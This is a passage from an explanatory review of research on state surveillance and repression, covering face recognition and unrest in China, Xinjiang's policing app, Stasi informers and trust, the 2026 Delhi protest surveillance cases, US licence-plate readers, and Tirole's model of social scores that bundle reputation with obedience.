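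Titova and colleagues also estimated repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression rose, while their index of total repression, which also counts activists who stay at home out of fear, remained close to its maximum throughout. They interpret this as a sign that Russia hid more of its repression before it invaded Ukraine. However, the index can fall far below its maximum only if repression is frequently visible and also sharply lowers the public's opinion of the opposition, so a value near the maximum is less informative than it seems. The estimates also rely on polls by a firm with links to the government, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the method.

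Some regimes publicize their repression. Iran executed protesters after the 2022 uprising, and Saudi Arabia announced a mass execution of Shia dissidents. The obvious motive is to frighten people, but fear plays little part in the model by Titova and colleagues because its activists already know how likely repression is. Real activists have to estimate that likelihood, and a public execution raises their estimate. A ruler therefore has to choose between frightening people with public repression and hiding the fact that others are resisting.

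Titova and colleagues suggest one way around this choice. If repression reveals that activists exist, a regime can obscure this by also punishing people who pose no threat, so that an arrest no longer proves that anyone was organising. An inaccurate surveillance tool would have the same effect by accident. When police arrest thousands of people whom software has wrongly flagged, the neighbours of those arrested learn very little about how many real organisers there are.

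## What state surveillance has done to protest and trust

Governments usually watch most closely where they expect trouble, so places with many cameras or informers may have more protest even if surveillance doesn't encourage it. Or they may have less protest because their police are harsher in general. Two studies, one of China and one of East Germany, address this problem by using differences that arose partly by chance. The evidence from Xinjiang, Delhi and the United States consists of software, court filings and search records, which show how surveillance works and who can act on it but don't measure its effects.

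### Unrest and face recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) studied whether Chinese authorities buy more face recognition after unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They measured unrest using 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports worldwide. The events include protests, demands (such as for a leader to resign) and threats (such as a boycott). To measure purchases, they searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

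The researchers compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next. An increase of about 18 unrest events (one standard deviation) was followed in the next quarter by roughly 0.7 more face-recognition contracts from security agencies (0.20 standard deviations). The average prefecture had 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and fell back in later quarters.

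Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that happened partly by chance. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, that best predicted unrest. One of the best was thunder in a prefecture on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Where it thunders on such a day has nothing to do with police budgets. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Security agencies also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits worked at desks.

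The second question is harder, because prefectures with the most face recognition are often those that had the most unrest. The researchers therefore asked how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it, and whether it rose less where security agencies had already bought more of the software. With everything in standard deviations, their basic estimate is

extra unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × face recognition already bought) × favourable weather.

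| Face recognition bought earlier | Extra unrest when the weather favours it |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.69 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.46 |

Each standard deviation increase in face recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where agencies had bought many cameras as well as the software, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no measurable difference, presumably because officers still had to work out who was in the pictures.

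### How far to trust the Chinese result

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the basic version, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

Face recognition purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so a prefecture that bought a lot might also have had more informers or a tougher party secretary. Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect from face recognition bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that well-run or technologically advanced prefectures simply have less unrest. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result. But the estimate for these public bodies is also slightly negative, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true effect could be the same as for police purchases.

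Data drawn from news reports may also undercount unrest if police with better tools clear a street before reporters hear about it. The researchers reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, which can help Beijing monitor local officials, and that Radio Free Asia's counts are very similar. Their point about censorship is a little hard to reconcile with the finding by King, Pan and Roberts that censors removed posts about gatherings, though that study covered social media rather than news.

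The data also don't show how the software affects protest. Police may have detained organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the police to recognise them, and either would lead to fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

They did find that surveillance spending pays for better technology. Firms that won security contracts after local unrest went on to release more software for both commercial customers and the government. They also counted 176 export deals by Chinese face-recognition firms. If they are right, repression in one prefecture can make surveillance tools better or cheaper for buyers elsewhere.

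### Inside Xinjiang's data platform

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how one surveillance system works, whereas procurement records show what the police bought but not how they used it. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has run a campaign of mass detention in Xinjiang, a north-western region home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Credible estimates put up to a million people in political education camps. Officials in the region use a phone app to send data to a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to reverse engineer it.

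The app has forms for a person's height, blood type, car, bank account and political affiliation, which the system links to their national identity number. The central system also receives data from checkpoints and cameras, and tracks phones, identity cards, vehicles and the use of electricity and petrol stations. It flags what officials call "micro-clues", which include:

- using more electricity than normal
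- using a phone registered to someone else
- leaving one's registered area without police permission
- being related to someone who has a new phone number

Officers also record whether people use any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. The app treats "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious.

When the system flags someone, it sends an officer an "investigative mission" with questions to ask and a box to mark if the person seems suspicious. Some of those flagged end up in the camps. Police interrogate them without a lawyer, and Human Rights Watch has documented torture.

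Little of this needs AI. Most of the rules seem to be of the form "if the driver is not the registered owner of the car, investigate". Officials did the rest. Since 2014 the regional authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, and one complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and the authorities can also detain officials they consider disloyal. In 2018, then, labour was the main limit on the system. Software that reads messages and writes up its conclusions could remove much of that limit.

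False accusations weaken deterrence, so rules this broad should be poor at deterring any particular act. Someone who never criticises the government can still come under suspicion because of her electricity bill. But people were still frightened, and many interviewees said they avoided communicating anything of substance. A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that people didn't know which apps or files on their phones counted as unlawful.

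Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to the central system, so it saw the forms but no data. Its copy dates from November 2017, and it could not recreate some screens. The Chinese government says that its systems target terrorists precisely, and in 2019 it reported arresting nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of the behaviours the system looks for have no clear link to terrorism. Since the app arrived together with the camps and checkpoints, nobody can say how much the app alone has reduced protest.

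### What informers did to trust in East Germany

East Germany had no face recognition, but its surveillance ended long enough ago for researchers to follow its effects for two decades. In the 1980s the Stasi, the state security ministry, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, or roughly one informer for every 120 people. Informers kept their normal jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests. People it suspected could lose a university place or a promotion, and their relatives could suffer too. It also spread distorted stories about its targets, with enough truth to be believable.

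*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses Stasi files to work out what share of each county's population were informers. The share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Part of this variation arose because the Stasi's district offices could decide for themselves how to watch their territory, even though East Berlin ran almost everything else centrally, and some offices recruited far more informers than others. Two counties on either side of a district border could therefore have the same laws and similar economies but different numbers of informers.

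The researchers compared people in such pairs of counties. A county might still have had more informers because its people were unusually restive, so the researchers used only the part of the difference in informer numbers they could predict from numbers in the rest of the district. Their data came from a survey that began questioning East Germans in June 1990. They classified people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if those people later moved.

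This table shows what went with one standard deviation more informers. The first five rows are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Outcome after 1990 | Simple comparison of all counties | Border comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Reciprocal behaviour | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Intention to vote | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Interest in politics | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Political engagement | +0.05 | −0.18 |
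| Share of time unemployed | +0.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 0 | −1.6 points |
| Income | −4.1% | −5.6% |

The border comparison implies that the share of people intending to vote was 4.5 percentage points lower and that workers earned about €84 a month less, roughly the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling. The fall in trust is small for any one person, but it affected whole counties for years. Political interest and engagement were lower as soon as Germany reunified, while the effects on income and unemployment appeared only in the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues take this order as a sign that the loss of trust came first and caused some of the economic harm, partly because people got less education. The effects shrank somewhat in the 2000s and were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had lived under the Stasi only as children.

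The main reason for caution is the first column, a simple comparison in which people in counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The negative effect on trust appears only when the researchers compare neighbours across district borders, so the finding depends on those borders being arbitrary. Some historical evidence supports this. The government drew the borders hastily in 1952, with last-minute changes, and gave the districts no power to make laws. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi may have placed more informers where people had been more trusting and the economy more promising, which would hide the damage in a simple comparison.

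Turnout was already lower in heavily watched counties at the two national elections of 1990, the first of which took place while East Germany still existed. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people lost trust after 1990, when they learned how many informers there had been.

### Does monitoring destroy the cooperation it might build?

Lichter and colleagues tried to measure civic capital, the shared values and beliefs that help a group overcome free riding. Monitoring is also supposed to reduce free riding, and it often did in the public goods experiments, but the Stasi's monitoring seems to have made free riding harder to overcome.

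Players in those experiments saw what everyone had contributed, whereas East Germans saw nothing of what the informers reported. They learned only that any neighbour might be an informer, which gave them a reason to trust people less. Indirect reciprocity depends on people talking honestly about one another, and the informers were there to catch honest talk. The Stasi also made gossip less reliable by spreading false stories. As a result, people had less of the information that lets a group reward its contributors, even though the Stasi was collecting a great deal of it.

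It is less clear that cameras would do the same. A camera on a lamp post can identify a protester without giving her a reason to suspect her friends. Software that reads group chats might be closer to the Stasi, because one member's phone can expose everyone else in the group, even if its owner doesn't mean to inform on them. Surveillance in Xinjiang uses both people and software. Officials stay in Muslim families' homes, and the app has forms for the names and phone numbers of a person's relatives.

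The study compares places in East Germany that had more secret informers with places that had fewer, so it doesn't show that all monitoring harms trust. Nothing in East Germany resembled a list that neighbours kept of one another's contributions, with no police behind it. The study does suggest that the harm from informers can outlast the government that caused it by many years.

### Face recognition at the Delhi protests

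In India, the government has used similar tools on protesters who can take it to court. In June 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party, a protest group, held a demonstration with police permission at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site. According to Free Press Journal, officials said police would use security cameras and about 270 body-worn cameras to document the event and ensure transparency. On 20 July students gathered there to march on Parliament. The wider protests were about leaked exam papers, according to Pakistan Today's *AI surveillance challenge at India protest* (2026).

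By 23 July campaigners had asked the Delhi High Court to look into the surveillance, as Kava and Karunakaran, in *Explained*, reported. They wanted the police to destroy the data from the protest and the court to set limits on face recognition. A member of India's upper house, A. A. Rahim, then took a similar case to the Supreme Court. Much of what the public knows comes from the two sides' filings, and they disagree:

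| | What police and officials say | What petitioners allege |
|---|---|---|
| Whose faces | The software matched 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July and keeps no profiles of other protesters | Police collected biometric data from protesters, journalists and other members of the public |
| Databases | The system holds people accused of serious offences, not traffic fines | Police linked protesters' data to permanent national criminal databases |
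| Equipment | Security cameras and body-worn cameras | Drones, a mobile command vehicle and smart glasses as well, with private companies holding the data |
| Purpose | Keeping order and preventing crime | Police had earlier said the software was for tracing missing people and identifying the dead |

The police figures come from a sworn statement reported in Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, which puts on record that police used face recognition at the protest and how many matches they say it made. The allegations come from Rahim's *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026) and from his lawyer's remarks in court, reported in The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). According to the petition, police admitted in reply to a freedom-of-information request that they had never assessed the software's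 effect on privacy.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. To find 2,873 people in a crowd, software has to scan every face the cameras can see. The police statement is about whose profiles the system keeps, so it could be true even if the system checked every protester. People accused of an offence are not necessarily guilty, and the database could include someone whom police charged with a serious crime at an earlier demonstration. The police said that 92 of the 2,873 (about 3%) were linked to more than ten cases each.

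India has no law specifically on face recognition, so judges have to apply general principles. The Supreme Court's Puttaswamy ruling on privacy requires an intrusion to have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose and be proportionate to that purpose. Rahim argues that the surveillance fails all three tests.

The Supreme Court has moved faster on arrests than on face recognition. On 24 July it agreed to hear a complaint about police treatment of the students, and on 3 August it stepped in again because an earlier order was being misused to deny protection from arrest to students accused of minor offences, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2026). Police had already matched 2,873 people by the end of July, but the court took up a further challenge to face recognition at protest sites only on 3 November. Jain (2026) reports in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*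 that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy people can reasonably expect in public.

### Licence-plate cameras in the United States

American police have built a network of automatic licence-plate readers, which photograph each passing vehicle and record its plate, the place and the time. The best-known supplier, Flock Safety, lets police departments that opt in search one another's camera records, so an officer can look up a car's movements in other states. By default, Flock deletes the records after 30 days.

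Police argue that the cameras find stolen cars, abducted children and suspects who have left town, and save detectives days of work. They add that licence plates exist so that others can identify cars, and that any officer at the roadside could write one down.

The courts have partly agreed. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that drivers cannot expect privacy in their movements on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. But it said the ruling did not call into question ordinary tools such as security cameras. Licence-plate networks fall between phone records and security cameras. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts held that four cameras on two bridges were too few to require a warrant, but that a large enough network might.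 In Norfolk, Virginia, a resident sued over the city's 176 cameras, which he found had logged his car 526 times in about four and a half months. A federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026.

State laws on license plate records differ widely. New Hampshire makes police delete most plate records within three minutes, so they can spot a stolen car but can't look up where someone was last week.

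The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, analyzed logs of about 12 million Flock searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 police agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes. The logs can't show whether fear of being tracked kept anyone from protesting.

### When a supplier refuses

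Governments can legally hold much of the data they could use against protesters. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant, and until recently there were too many records for anyone to read them all. This was one of the issues in a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department in early 2026.

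The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its terms' restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that mass surveillance was already illegal, that it had no interest in doing it, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

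In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours and later added wording against domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

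The two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. If "lawful" covers buying location data in bulk and having a model analyse it, a promise to obey the law rules out less than most people would assume. But a company's terms of service protect citizens only weakly, because citizens can't vote on them or enforce them, and a government can switch suppliers.

### Who sees, who punishes and who can intervene

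| Case | Who sees | Who punishes | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cities | Local security agencies | The same agencies and party-controlled courts | No independent court |
| Xinjiang | Police and officials who visit homes | Police, who can send people to camps without trial | No independent court |
| East Germany | Stasi officers, through informers | The Stasi, employers and universities | No independent court; citizens could read their files after 1990 |
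| Delhi, 2026 | City police and, allegedly, private companies | Police can arrest, but courts convict | The High Court and the Supreme Court |
| US licence plates | Police departments that share data, and their supplier | Police can arrest, but courts convict | Federal and state courts, and state lawmakers |

Surveillance is one-sided in all five cases, and the cases differ most in how much the watcher can do alone. In Xinjiang, one organisation can flag a person, question him and lock him up. Police in Delhi and the United States need a judge's help to imprison someone for long. This lowers *L*, the loss that a protester faces, but not to zero, because an arrest or a lost job can be punishment enough.

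Courts can act only on surveillance they know about. Delhi's police had to tell the Supreme Court how many people their software had matched, whereas Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer an app to learn what Xinjiang's police were looking for. In China it is almost impossible for people to find out what information the government holds on them, and East Germans could do so only after their state had collapsed. But disclosure can also frighten people. The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study seem to have become more cautious after learning about existing surveillance. Students in Delhi can likewise learn from the court filings that let Indian judges examine face recognition that the police may check their faces at the next march.

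## Social scores that tie reputation to obedience

The security agencies in those cases found and punished people themselves, which took a lot of staff. A government can instead get citizens to do some of the punishing by publishing a social score, a rating that combines a person's behaviour from several settings. People use the score to decide whom to trust, so if the government also gives bad scores to people who disobey it, disobedience makes them look untrustworthy. Tirole uses the term bundling for making one score depend on both decent conduct and obedience to an authority. He analyses it by adding a second choice to his image-concern model.

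### How bundling works

As before, each person first decides whether to help others. She also decides whether to obey the authority, which might mean staying away from protests, avoiding certain books or attending official ceremonies. Most people find obeying unpleasant. When they deal with a stranger, they want to know whether he is decent and don't care whether he obeys.

The government sees whether each person obeys and whether they treat others decently. If it publishes separate records of the two, obedience does nothing for anyone's reputation, so only people who enjoy obeying do it. If it publishes a single score that is good only for people who do both, a decent person who disobeys gets the same bad score as a selfish one. Strangers can't tell them apart, so a decent person has to obey to look decent.

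In a hypothetical town of strangers, people know only what the government publishes about one another. A good turn is worth *e* = 1 to the recipient and costs the person doing it *c* = 1. People's taste for doing good, *v*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the weight they put on strangers' opinions is *ν* = 0.6. (This is Tirole's *ν*, not the surveillance rate in the model of dissent.) Obeying costs everyone 0.1. A good record again raises strangers' estimate of a person's *v* by 0.5, so it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to that person.

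- With separate records, a person does good turns if *v* − 1 + 0.3 is above zero. Her *v* must be above 0.7, so 30% of people behave well. Nobody obeys.
- With one score, she also has to pay the 0.1, so her *v* must be above 0.8. Then 20% of people do both, and the other 80% do neither.

The single score reduces dissent from 100% to 80%, but it also reduces decent conduct, because people whose *v* is between 0.7 and 0.8 no longer find a good score worth the trouble. The table adds a town with no published information. The payoffs include the good turns a person receives and the value of her reputation.

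| | Nothing published | Separate records | One score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave well | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Obey | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Payoff of someone who does neither | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Payoff of the most generous person | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Everyone in this town is better off with one bundled score than with no records, because strangers who know nothing about one another have no reason to help. Tirole expects a government that introduces such a score to advertise this gain in trust. Citizens who compare the score with what they had before may welcome it, even though separate records would serve them all better.

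### When bundling works

In the example, the single score makes 20% of people obey, but it leaves the town worse off by 0.095 per person because people do fewer good turns and dislike obeying. It therefore suits a ruler only if they value one person's obedience at more than 0.475, nearly half of what a good turn is worth to the person who receives it.

A benevolent government could do the same calculation. Suppose that "obeying" means saving water in a drought, and that each person who does so benefits others by more than 0.475. The single score then makes the town better off, because it rewards a contribution that would not otherwise affect people's reputations. Whether bundling helps or harms people depends on what the second act is worth to them, which the ruler may judge poorly.

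Bundling also works badly on a population with many committed opponents. Suppose half the town would never obey. They can't get a good score, so they stop doing good turns. They also give everyone else an excuse, because a bad score may now reflect principle rather than selfishness. Only about 9% of the town would then behave well and obey, and the ruler would have to value each person's obedience at more than 2.1 for the score to be worthwhile.

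A score that ties reputation to obedience depends on people not knowing one another well. If Ann's neighbours have seen how she treats people, they learn nothing new about her decency from a bad score, so she can disobey without losing their good opinion. Tirole notes that the Uyghurs have close ties and a strong aversion to the government's demands. By his model, a score would have little influence on them, which fits the government's reliance on camps and police in Xinjiang. But neighbours rarely see everything, and a score can still affect their opinions where their own knowledge is incomplete.

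The government must also prevent rival ratings. A private company with the same data would leave obedience out of its score, because its customers want to know only who is reliable. Everyone would then ignore the official score. Tirole notes that China has not given private credit-rating systems a permanent licence, but he does not know whether preventing rival ratings is the reason.

Finally, the government must publish the formula and stick to it, while hiding how each person did on each part. If officials could choose scores afterwards, they would reward supporters and punish opponents regardless of their conduct. The scores would then contain no information about decency, and nobody would consult them. A secretive and vindictive ruler therefore benefits less from a score than one who follows published rules.

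Chinese pilot schemes have added material penalties, such as higher prices for services for people on a blacklist, to the loss of reputation. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for a bad score raises the share who behave well and obey from 20% to 25%. The same penalty for disobedience alone would have no effect, because it is smaller than the burden of obeying, which is 0.1. Such penalties work only when they apply to things that people can't easily buy for one another, such as passports and train tickets.

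### When the company people keep lowers their score

A government that knows who associates with whom can go further and give a bad score to anyone who deals with a dissenter. Tirole calls this guilt by association. The model now has four steps:

1. People decide whether to obey, and everyone can see what they chose.
2. They decide whom to deal with, and both sides have to agree.
3. They decide whether to do good turns for the people they deal with.
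4. The government gives a good score only to people who obeyed, behaved well and avoided everyone who disobeyed.

Suppose that 20% of the town would never obey, that obeying still costs the rest 0.1, and that each relationship is worth 0.4 in itself. With the other numbers unchanged, the model gives these results:

| | Separate records | One score | One score that counts associates |
|---|---|---|---|
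| Obey | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Behave well | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Possible relationships that people refuse | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The 20% who behave well in the last column are what Tirole calls model citizens. They refuse to deal with dissenters to keep their good scores. The other 60% who obey do no good turns and accept a bad score. They obey only because the model citizens would otherwise shun them, and each would then lose 0.2 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.28, more than the 0.1 they lose by obeying. So a government can make most people obey without punishing them itself, as long as a fifth of the town wants to keep a good score.

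This depends on what people expect of one another, because the same numbers also allow an outcome in which everyone disobeys. Anyone who wanted a good score would then have to give up every relationship, losing 0.4 to gain at most 0.3 in reputation. Widespread defiance at the start can therefore sustain itself, as in the model of dissent by Daymude and colleagues.

Tirole shows that when a social score penalizes people for their associates, they may drop a close friend to keep their standing with strangers. He compares this to East Germany, where people cut valuable ties under much cruder surveillance. The penalty has no effect in a town where everyone knows everyone well, because nobody there needs the score, but most people have both close friends and dealings with strangers.

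Organisations without police use similar methods. Jehovah's Witnesses treat some kinds of association with expelled members as a serious sin. A strict church can expel people for drinking too much or for questioning its authority, and outsiders who hear only of the expulsion can't tell which it was. When the travel site Booking.com ranks hotels, it considers whether they pay their commission on time, which matters much more to Booking.com than to travellers. Zhima Credit, a private Chinese score, has taken the scores of a person's friends into account.

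### Objections to the model

Tirole describes his paper as "best viewed as an exercise in (social) science fiction". He does not claim that governments or platforms have caused such harm on a large scale. He wrote the paper to help people design legal safeguards in advance.

Bundling has no effect on people whose acquaintances never check the score. Someone choosing a business partner might look it up, but someone choosing a friend probably wouldn't. Tirole also assumes that the government measures conduct accurately and acts as one body. In practice, ministries and cities have different goals, and he mentions Chinese pilots that gave points for voluntary work in rural services, which got local governments some cheap labour. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who know others are rating them become guarded and fake their opinions.

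Citizens may overestimate how well the score measures decency, especially when it is new, and so shun dissenters more than the formula justifies. This likely mistake would strengthen bundling.

Whether strangers can directly see who disobeys matters less. In the example with one score, everyone with a bad score disobeys, so seeing someone disobey doesn't help strangers tell which people with bad scores are decent.

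### What China has built

China's national social credit system, announced in 2014, still consists mostly of separate records and blacklists that different authorities run for different purposes. It has no single score for every citizen, contrary to many foreign accounts. In March 2025, the State Council and the Communist Party's central office published 23 measures to put the system under unified rules. A national law on the system had still not passed in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

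The best-known blacklist names people who defy court rulings, often by not paying a debt. The Supreme People's Court started it in 2013 (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). The court publishes their names and partly hidden identity numbers, and bars them from buying plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets and luxury goods. The list shrank for the first time in 2024 and by another 5.2% in 2025 (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*).

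A court official told reporters the decline shows that enforcement and the social credit system are having an effect. The share of civil judgments that people obey voluntarily also rose in 2025. But courts decide whom to add and remove, so the length of the list partly reflects their policy. Zhitong Finance (2025) reported that in 2024 courts added 23.4% fewer entries than the year before and cleared 35.4% more. These figures don't measure how many debtors paid because of the list.

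Debtors can also get around it. Cao describes a man named Gu who bought plane and train tickets despite the ban, took 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. He was one of 4,461 people whom courts convicted in 2025 for refusing to comply with rulings.

The debtor list records one kind of conduct that a lender would want to know about, so it is not a clear case of bundling. Several local pilots came much closer. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started residents at 1,000 points. Under a 2016 rule that the city has since replaced, residents lost 50 points for spreading "harmful information" online and gained 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition, as Zeyi Yang reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters about a medical dispute.

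The city of Qingzhen rated people on more than 1,000 criteria. Tirole cites the legal scholar Dai, who argued that the schemes in Qingzhen and Suining showed how freely Chinese authorities might use low scores to discourage online complaints, petitions and protests. These schemes had the elements of Tirole's model, but nobody has shown that they made residents more obedient. Rongcheng's old formula was also fairly open about what it punished, and a resident who could prove that he had lost points over a medical dispute would keep much of his reputation for decency.

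Scoring has gone further for companies. In April 2026 the government announced unified rules for rating them, mainly to help small firms get loans, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* explains that under the 2025 measures, authorities can deny "seriously dishonest" businesses government funds, tax incentives and permission to issue securities. Companies have reportedly faced guilt by association too. Tirole cites a 2019 report that officials had warned a foreign company that its partner's customs rating would affect its own.

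Recent rules also make it easier to recover from a bad record. New procedures for removing companies' negative records took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025). Under the People's Bank of China's notice *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), individuals' financial credit records no longer show late payments of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers don't have to apply. These financial records are separate from the court blacklist.

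In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 Chinese citizens by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of social credit schemes. Some may have hidden their doubts, and an online sample leaves out many poorer and older people. But even sincere approval is weak evidence that the schemes are harmless, because the model predicts it if people compare the schemes with a past in which they had little protection from swindlers.

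### Experiments with scores

In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags tested how a score affects trust among strangers. In a Munich laboratory, 148 people, mostly students, played a repeated trust game in random pairs within groups of four. Each player received 10 units per round. The first player chose how much to send, the experimenters doubled it, and the second player chose how much to return.

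In two of the three versions, a scoring system graded each player from A to E on how fairly he had returned money, and first players could look up their partner's grade. In the opaque version, players knew their own grade but not how close they were to losing it. In the transparent version, they also saw their points and the point range for each grade. In the version without scores, players who had been unfair received only reminders to treat others fairly.

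| | No score | Opaque score | Transparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sent, out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Share of the doubled amount returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Gap between the highest and lowest earners in a group, per round | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The transparent score made people more trusting and more trustworthy, while the opaque one improved only trustworthiness. This fits Tirole's point that a score works better when people understand it. But transparency also made players harsher towards low-rated partners. With other factors held constant, they sent a partner with a C about 6.7 units less than a partner with an A, compared with 3.5 units less in the opaque version.

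Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, reached the opposite result with a different kind of score. Participants answered questions about their education, finances, social status and moral behaviour, then received an A, B or C that was supposedly based on their answers but actually random. In a public goods game with 1,116 online participants, people contributed less when they could see one another's scores. Those with an A cut their contributions most, and everyone gave less to groups with low scores.

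In a trust game with 773 students, senders transferred about 0.17 fewer credits out of 10 when scores were visible. The round without scores came first, so the order of play may explain part of the drop. More worryingly, receivers returned less to senders with lower scores, even when those senders had sent the same amount. In a third study, according to Rotterdam School of Management, participants saw what players had contributed in an earlier game and still judged low scorers more harshly than high scorers who had behaved the same way.

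The difference between the scores probably explains the opposite results. In Munich, the score measured the behaviour that the next partner cared about, and players could protect it by being fair. Genevsky's score supposedly measured a person's whole life, was unrelated to how they played, and didn't change with their behaviour. It gave people a reason to distrust some partners but no reason to behave better themselves. Real scores fall between the two, since they carry some information, but often about something other than the decision at hand.

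Participants also objected when a score had consequences in settings unrelated to what it measured. In *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions* (Loefflad and Grossklags, 2024), people with good scores thought much better of such a score than people with bad ones. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023), transparency made people feel that a system harmed their privacy more, which weakened their intention to comply.

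None of these experiments included an authority that demanded obedience, so they did not test bundling itself. They do support two things it depends on: strangers use a score when they have little other information, and people change their behaviour to protect their own scores. Genevsky's results also suggest that people keep trusting a score after seeing evidence against it, which would help a government that had mixed politics into its scores.

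### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. The ban applies to companies as well as governments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

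A score that barred people from buying train tickets for criticising a mayor would break both rules. Tirole instead suggests leaving divisive issues and people's associates out of scores altogether. His rule would be easier to check, because an inspector could look at a score's inputs without tracing every use of it. It would also cover the case in his model where the government imposes no penalty and lets strangers draw their own conclusions. The EU's ban would cover that case only if being shunned by strangers counts as bad treatment caused by the score, which is unclear.

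The line between related and unrelated settings is also hard to draw. A landlord who checks a tenant's record of paying rent stays within one setting, but checking the tenant's record of repaying loans could count as moving to another setting or as staying within the broad setting of paying what one owes.

Many kinds of scoring fall outside the ban. Genicot points out in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that China's plans inspired the ban, yet public and private bodies in Europe already score people for many purposes, including credit. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use that companies must control. EU data protection law adds some limits, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision about a person when a bank or landlord relies heavily on it.

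The ban also covers only AI systems that score people. A blacklist like the Chinese courts' can run on a simple database, so a European version might not be covered, even though the ban was meant to stop unrelated penalties such as refusing someone a train ticket over an unpaid debt. Ratings of companies, such as Booking.com's ranking of hotels, are generally not covered either.

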